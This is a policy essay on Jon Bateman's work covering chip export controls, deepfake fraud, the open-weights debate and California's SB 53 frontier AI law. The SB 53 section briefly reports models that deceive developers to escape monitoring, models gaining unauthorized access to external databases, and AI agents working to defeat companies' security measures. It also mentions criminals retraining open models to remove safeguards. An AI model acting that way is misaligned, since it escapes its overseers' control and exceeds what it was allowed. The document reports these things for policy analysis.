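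Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, made the best case for these rules. In a speech that September at a conference of the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Schmidt chairs, he said the United States had previously tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead in key technologies. He argued that some technologies, including advanced chips, were so fundamental that the country now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". The war in Ukraine had also encouraged officials to see export controls as a weapon. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of the lessons of Cold War export controls, Sullivan called them "a new strategic asset" that could even degrade an adversary's abilities on the battlefield.

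A Carnegie analysis from October 2022 also explained a practical argument for restricting chipmaking machinery. Under earlier rules, any company in the world that used American technology to make chips needed a license to sell them to Huawei. These rules hurt Huawei badly, but they would stop working once China could make advanced chips itself. To keep them effective, Washington had to restrict the machinery as well. This is awkward for a centrist because it suggests that a narrow restriction may not stay narrow. Bateman could reply that his restrictions were meant only to gain time and didn't have to last.

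He responded to the new rules in *Biden Is Now All-In on Taking Out China* (*Foreign Policy*, 2022), writing that the restrictionists had "won the strategy debate inside the Biden administration". He thought the economic damage to China would be far out of proportion to the military and intelligence concerns that officials cited, and that Washington had barely consulted its partners. He called the policy "quasi-containment" and summed up its message as "China's technological rise will be slowed at any price." That December, *Politico* published a similar warning by him, *The Fevered Anti-China Attitude in Washington Is Going to Backfire*.

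One of his criticisms is in tension with his own report. In *Foreign Policy* he objected that the government had presented the rules as a security measure when they would mainly do economic harm. But in April he had advised it to keep justifying new restrictions on national security grounds, even when economic competition was the initial motive, to avoid accusations of breaking world trade rules. He had also suggested keeping the criteria for strategic industries confidential, though elsewhere in the report he urged Washington to explain its aims openly. This tension does not affect his objections to the scale of the rules or the lack of consultation.

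That December, Bateman told a military audience that cooperationists had almost disappeared from politics, according to NSI's summary of the talk. He advised the Pentagon to explain what new technologies meant for national security but not to try to drive the debate, because the restrictions would now greatly affect civilians too.

Some restrictionists were considering going further. In *Jointly Deterring Beijing through Semiconductors* (2023), Matthew Pottinger, formerly Trump's deputy national security adviser, asked whether the United States and its partners should also restrict technology behind the leading edge, to prolong China's dependence on imported chips. He reasoned that military strength might no longer be enough to deter China from war, so the United States needed economic means as well. Bateman's report points toward rejecting this, because selling ordinary chips funds American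 research and because technology restrictions should rarely serve as leverage for other purposes. But he allowed exceptions for a few supreme priorities, such as climate change, and preventing a war over Taiwan would seem to qualify too.

### What has happened since

Bateman soon got the investment he wanted. In July 2022 Congress approved about $52 billion for the American chip industry, and in his December talk he said the government had gone on the offensive more than ever before. But the government also greatly expanded the restrictions, so it followed only half of his advice.

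Bateman's concern about allies looked justified at first. The October rules took effect without any other country's support, as War on the Rocks' *How to Win Friends and Choke China's Chip Supply* (2023) pointed out. But Japan and the Netherlands, which make much of the world's chip machinery, adopted their own restrictions in 2023. That supports the judgment of Biden's officials, who had gambled that other countries would follow.

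Later events support Bateman's view of retaliation, as they were close to the cycle he had described. In December 2024, a day after the United States tightened its chip rules, China banned exports to the United States of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics. In October 2025, soon after the United States extended its Entity List restrictions to subsidiaries of listed companies, China announced sweeping controls on rare earths. To stop the cycle, the United States had to suspend its new measure for a year, and China agreed to do the same.

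Bateman was less accurate about American politics. He had expected restrictions to accumulate because no president would want to look weak by removing them, and until early 2025 they did. In April 2025 the second Trump administration also blocked sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits. It reversed that decision in July, and in December Trump said Nvidia could sell China the more powerful H200 if the US government received 25 percent of the revenue. Esposito and Sergi (2026) wrote in *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft* that by April 2026 a standoff between Congress, the White House and the chip industry had replaced the old consensus. Bateman had also expected decoupling to gradually silence companies that profit from trade with China, but Nvidia became one of the most influential voices in the debate.

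The loosening doesn't amount to a centrist policy either. Officials linked the H20 decision to negotiations over rare earths, and Bateman had warned against using technology restrictions as bargaining chips. He would probably prefer an option in Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence*, under which the government would permit or block chip sales based on the chips' performance, using a scale that it adjusts as the technology improves. The alternatives are to ban all such sales or to keep the existing thresholds.

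The most disputed question is how the restrictions have affected China's own industry. China responded with an all-out effort to develop its own chips, according to CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* (2025), and the Asia Society also found that the restrictions had accelerated Chinese investment. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometer chip that a Chinese company had made on older Dutch machines, without extreme ultraviolet lithography. This evidence supports Bateman's view that restrictions can only delay China's progress. But China was already pursuing self-sufficiency before 2022, so the restrictions explain only part of the effort.

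Restrictionists can reply that a delay is valuable in itself. CSIS agreed that keeping the most advanced chip technology from China made sense for national security, but thought export restrictions alone were not enough. Bateman had also written that restrictions were worthwhile if they durably set back China's military modernization. Progress in phone chips doesn't settle whether the October 2022 rules have had that effect.

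Bateman's 2022 analysis of AI partly supports both sides. Writing seven months before the release of ChatGPT, he doubted that any country could keep a lead in AI software for long, because research and algorithms spread so easily. Chinese developers now release strong models for free, which supports his view. But he also named chips as one of the few places in AI where a country might gain an outsized advantage, and this justifies the October 2022 rules more than he acknowledged in his article.

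Bateman's bet with Schmidt about warfare is still unsettled. In 2022, Bateman used a possible conflict over Taiwan within the next few years as his test case. He was certain that AI would not decide it, and thought the outcome would depend on China's skill at amphibious landings, Taiwan's will to fight and the position of American forces.

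## AI: deepfakes, open models and California's frontier law

In 2022 Bateman thought AI-driven warfare was a long way off, but he had already studied a much closer danger from AI, deepfakes. These are AI-generated video or audio of people saying or doing things they never said or did. Most research on them around 2020 dealt with politics and elections. In *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media in the Financial System*, Bateman (2020) asked how criminals might use them to steal money or manipulate markets.

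### Ten ways to steal with a deepfake

In February 2020, when the first publicly documented cases of deepfake fraud and extortion were only months old, Carnegie brought together more than thirty experts from finance, technology and regulation. They disagreed sharply about whether deepfakes would erode trust across the financial system or banks would adapt their existing checks. Because there was too little data to settle the question, Bateman wrote ten scenarios. In each, he took an existing crime, worked out how AI could improve it, and asked whether a criminal would find the improvement worth the trouble. He later assessed Russian hacking in much the same way, by asking what it added to missiles and artillery.

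In one of Bateman's scenarios, a caller clones an executive's voice and persuades her assistant to wire money. This was already possible in 2020, but a leading seller of cloning software needed five minutes of recorded speech to make a convincing copy, and the caller had to type what the voice would say. A phishing email, by contrast, can go to every employee at once. Bateman therefore expected sophisticated criminals and corrupt insiders to adopt deepfakes, while many others would stay with "cheapfakes", which are made without AI.

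Four of the scenarios involve what Bateman called "narrowcast" fakes, which reach a few chosen victims through private channels such as phone calls. The other six involve "broadcast" fakes, such as an invented recording of a public figure that starts a bank run. Social media companies and journalists can catch broadcast fakes, but no one moderates phone calls. He thought policymakers had hardly noticed narrowcast fakes.

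He judged that neither kind seriously threatened the stability of the global financial system or of healthy, mature economies. But individuals, companies, emerging markets and countries already in a financial crisis could suffer real harm. In an article that August, Bateman wrote that deepfakes were growing but were far from the biggest threat of financial deception.

That distinction has held up fairly well. In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, sent fraudsters about $25 million after a video call in which the chief financial officer and other colleagues were deepfakes. This narrowcast attack harmed one company without disturbing any market. FS-ISAC, the financial industry's body for sharing information on cyber threats, described deepfakes as a potent emerging threat in *Deepfakes in the Financial Sector* (2024). The best-known broadcast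 case is a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon, which spread online in May 2023. American share prices dipped and recovered within minutes. But one picture on an ordinary trading day is a weak test, since Bateman had made an exception for countries in crisis.

His estimate of the effort involved has held up less well. Software can now clone a voice from a few seconds of audio and hold a conversation without anyone typing, so the labor he expected to limit these crimes has largely disappeared. Americans reported losing $667 million to imposter scams in 2019 and nearly $3 billion in 2024. Those totals include scams that need no AI, so they don't show how much of the increase is due to deepfakes.

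### Releasing a model's weights

Bateman restricted his ten scenarios to tools that were already widely available. Other tools were still under their makers' control, which he saw as a chance to limit their spread. By 2023 the AI field was split over the same issue with foundation models, large models trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, so that anyone can download and run it. Others keep the weights private and let customers use the model only through their own service.

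In April 2024 Carnegie hosted several days of talks on this dispute at the Bellagio Center in Italy. *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer et al. 2024) then listed seven areas of emerging agreement and seventeen open questions. The eighteen signatories included employees of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which kept their best models closed, and of Meta, which published the weights of its own. Others came from Hugging Face, which hosts open models, and from universities and policy organizations. Bateman is listed first and the other seventeen alphabetically, which suggests that he led the work. But the paper is a group statement, and none of the signatories committed their employers to anything.

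The dispute is difficult because publishing a model's weights creates both benefits and risks. Independent researchers can look for flaws, and a small company can adapt the model to its own language or trade without the developer's permission. A criminal can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and the developer can't see this happening or recall the copies. A company that keeps its weights private can watch for misuse and cut off a customer.

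The signatories agreed that publishing the weights tends to magnify a model's potential for both good and harm. They rejected a choice between open and closed models, partly because this often doesn't hold in practice. A company that keeps its model closed but barely monitors its customers gains little safety, and an open model that is expensive to run or works badly outside English does little to spread the benefits. Developers can also take intermediate steps, such as publishing the training data or documentation, giving selected researchers access, or releasing a model in stages. The signatories called staged release and selective access "precautionary friction", and considered it prudent for a small number of models with especially dangerous abilities.

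To decide which models those are, they proposed weighing a release's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to what people can already do with search engines and other models, against its marginal benefit. They accepted that such decisions depend partly on how much risk the decision-maker will tolerate, but said that companies should explain their reasons and apply them consistently. They also warned against equating open models with open-source software. Many open models have more restrictive licenses, and programmers can understand ordinary code far better than anyone can yet understand a model's weights.

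They also agreed that they lacked compelling evidence that any major AI company had released an open model it clearly shouldn't have. They called this judgment tentative because nobody knew how to measure a release's overall effect.

The seventeen questions range from how to test models to how rich countries should treat poorer ones. One is whether better testing would settle policy disputes, since people may agree on what a model can do and still disagree about when it becomes dangerous. Another is how to divide responsibility between companies and governments. The group suggested that developers might have to buy large amounts of insurance, so that insurers would press them to be careful. But insurers and their customers may spend years arguing over what a policy covers, as Bateman's work on NotPetya shows.

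Meta released Llama 3.1, then its most capable open model, on the day the statement appeared. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of a model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, and that August OpenAI released open-weight models while keeping its best ones closed. This fits the signatories' expectation that open and closed models would coexist. By April 2026 leading companies were increasingly restricting access to their most capable closed models because of the risks in hacking and biology, according to CSET's *‘Too Dangerous to Release’ Is Becoming AI’s New Normal* (2026).

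Opponents of open release could still object to the marginal-risk test. If each new model is only slightly more dangerous than those already available, every release may pass while the total danger keeps rising. The lack of evidence of past mistakes also offers little reassurance if the first clear mistake is irreversible.

Supporters of open models would dispute how much friction is justified and who should impose it. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centered AI, had argued that open models promote competition and distribute power, and delays imposed by a few large companies could undermine both. The security engineer Eric Rescorla, who writes as ekr (2026), also pointed out that using a company's hosted model means sending it data and trusting its answers, while a downloaded model may behave maliciously if its makers are untrustworthy. He therefore wanted trusted developers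 to offer both kinds. This argument matters more now that Chinese companies have published many of the best open models, because American restraint may send users to them. The 2024 statement leaves most of this disagreement unresolved, since it says society must draw a line in specific cases but doesn't draw one.

### California's attempt to gather evidence

California has since begun to answer some of the seventeen questions in law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Carnegie's *Trust but Verify*, published on 10 November 2026, is a guide to implementing this and similar laws. Scott Singer was the lead writer, and Bateman was one of twelve people in the writing group.

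The report begins with an "evidence dilemma" created by the speed at which AI changes. A government that acts early may lock in rules that don't work, but one that waits for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence. Companies know the most about their own models, so the law lets them design their own safety practices but makes them disclose those practices and the evidence behind them. Government bodies then check what the companies say. The approach comes from an expert group that Newsom convened in 2024. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then Carnegie's president, was one of the group's three leaders. The California Senate press release on the bill credits the group's recommendations.

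The law applies to developers that train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties, according to Secure Privacy, a compliance company. They must publish a safety framework and review it every year. They must also report on each new model's abilities and risks before releasing it, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to Brookings. The law protects employees who report dangers, which is useful because officials can't tell from a company's framework whether the company follows it.

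These thresholds spare small companies, but the amount of computing is only a rough guide to danger, since a developer with better methods might build a dangerous model with less. The legislature anticipated this and stated in the statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), that smaller companies' models might need further legislation.

The Bellagio group had noted that people in the field disagreed about whether incident reporting would work. Some expected reports to reveal important trends quickly, while others pointed out that earlier efforts had produced poor data and few fixes. Under SB 53, developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within fifteen days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

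The law defines such an incident narrowly. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), the definition covers theft of a model's weights, tampering with them, or loss of control of a model, if someone is killed or injured. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Finally, it covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

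If a model breaks out of a test and enters another company's database but nobody gets hurt, its developer may have no duty to report the incident unless the model also deceived the developer. Yet a regulator would most want to study near misses like this, because they show what might go wrong before it does. Singer's group wrote that models had already gained unauthorized access to external databases, and that California would have to make sure it received enough information about serious incidents. A broader definition would also have a drawback. The office must review every report a developer files, according to the statute's text at CounselStack, so important cases would be harder to find if companies reported every minor fault.

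The public will learn less than officials. The state may share reports with the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but it must consider trade secrets and security first, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). From 2027 the office will publish an annual summary. It will be anonymized, so readers won't know which models were involved, as Johnson (2025) reported for the news site CalMatters.

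### Too little or too much

Some critics think SB 53 requires too little of companies. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened the bill and removed safety and liability provisions. California Assembly staff wrote in their analysis that the bill set no particular standards and only required developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. A company could therefore publish a poor plan and still comply. A week after Carnegie's report appeared, Moses (2026) complained in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that developers write most of the disclosures themselves and that no law sets a standard a frontier model must meet before release.

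In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, arguing that fifty different sets of rules would burden companies, especially start-ups, and slow American innovation. The concern about start-ups hardly applies to SB 53, whose heaviest duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The argument about conflicting rules may become stronger as more states legislate, but so far the laws are similar. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes how New York and Illinois have also built theirs around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

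California is now moving toward the position of the first group of critics. Newsom vetoed a tougher bill in 2024, but in September 2026 he ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). His order, *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), cited individuals' apparent attempts to make bioweapons with AI, as well as AI agents that had worked to defeat AI companies' security measures.

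The resulting recommendations came out on 18 November, eight days after the Carnegie report. According to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. It could order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency. It could also cap "recursive self-improvement", in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

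Most of these proposals would need new legislation. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to act quickly when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Mandatory testing would also need competent testers who are independent of the companies they examine. Johnson (2026) reported in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that lawmakers were still learning about the pitfalls of relying on outside evaluators.

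Bateman and his co-writers had also said that further measures should follow SB 53, and that California needed better independent assessment and a response to recursive self-improvement. But if the state sets the standards itself, it will be trusting companies much less than it does under SB 53. It may also have to choose those standards before the first annual summary of incidents appears. The state would then face the evidence dilemma again, although officials can read individual reports earlier than the public.

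The report lists its contributors' later jobs. Cuéllar has joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, a member of the advisory group, has joined OpenAI, both large developers that SB 53 regulates. Michael Chen, another of the writers, now works at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. All three finished their work on the report before moving, according to its notes. The moves are a reason to look closely at the parts of the argument that rely on companies' expertise and good faith, particularly since Cuéllar also helped lead the group that first proposed the approach. They don't show that any of the three favored a future employer.

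### Data centers and other industries

Bateman gave more personal views on AI in July 2026, when he interviewed the independent researcher Andy Masley on his podcast. In *Data Centers Are Fine, Actually* (Bateman and Masley, 2026), they discussed whether data centers use too much water and electricity, and Masley said they generally don't. In the edited version, *Is AI as Bad for the Environment as Everyone Thinks?* (Bateman and Masley, 2026), Masley estimated that an average person would need roughly 200 to 1,000 chatbot prompts to raise their water use and emissions by 1 percent.

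That estimate is Masley's, and Bateman asked him whether such figures came from companies with a reason to skew them. But Bateman endorsed the broader argument. He said one of the biggest insights he took from Masley's work was that AI is an industry, so people should compare its use of resources with that of other industries. His own example was the factory farms of Loudoun County, Virginia, which also has an enormous concentration of data centers. He said the farms pollute and use a great deal of water and energy, but people object to them less because farming has a good reputation. By the end, he said most of the public and the commentators had accepted myths about the subject.

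He was more sympathetic to complaints about noise. He lives near traffic and said he would be very upset if a data center or any other industrial plant added to the sound. He proposed that local regulators set a single noise standard for every industry, one that covers the low hum that travels long distances.

Comparing a large number with figures from other industries is a sensible way to judge it, and Bateman had similarly compared deepfakes with ordinary fraud. But an estimate for a typical chatbot prompt is of little use for judging AI agents that work for hours, and a small share of the national total can still be a heavy burden on one town. Masley himself said that one of Elon Musk's data centers had caused unacceptable air pollution in poor communities.

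Bateman is less confident about some other dangers from AI than he is about water and electricity. In the November report on SB 53, he and his co-writers said that risks once considered hypothetical had become "serious, documented concerns", and that incidents would probably become more frequent as models improved.
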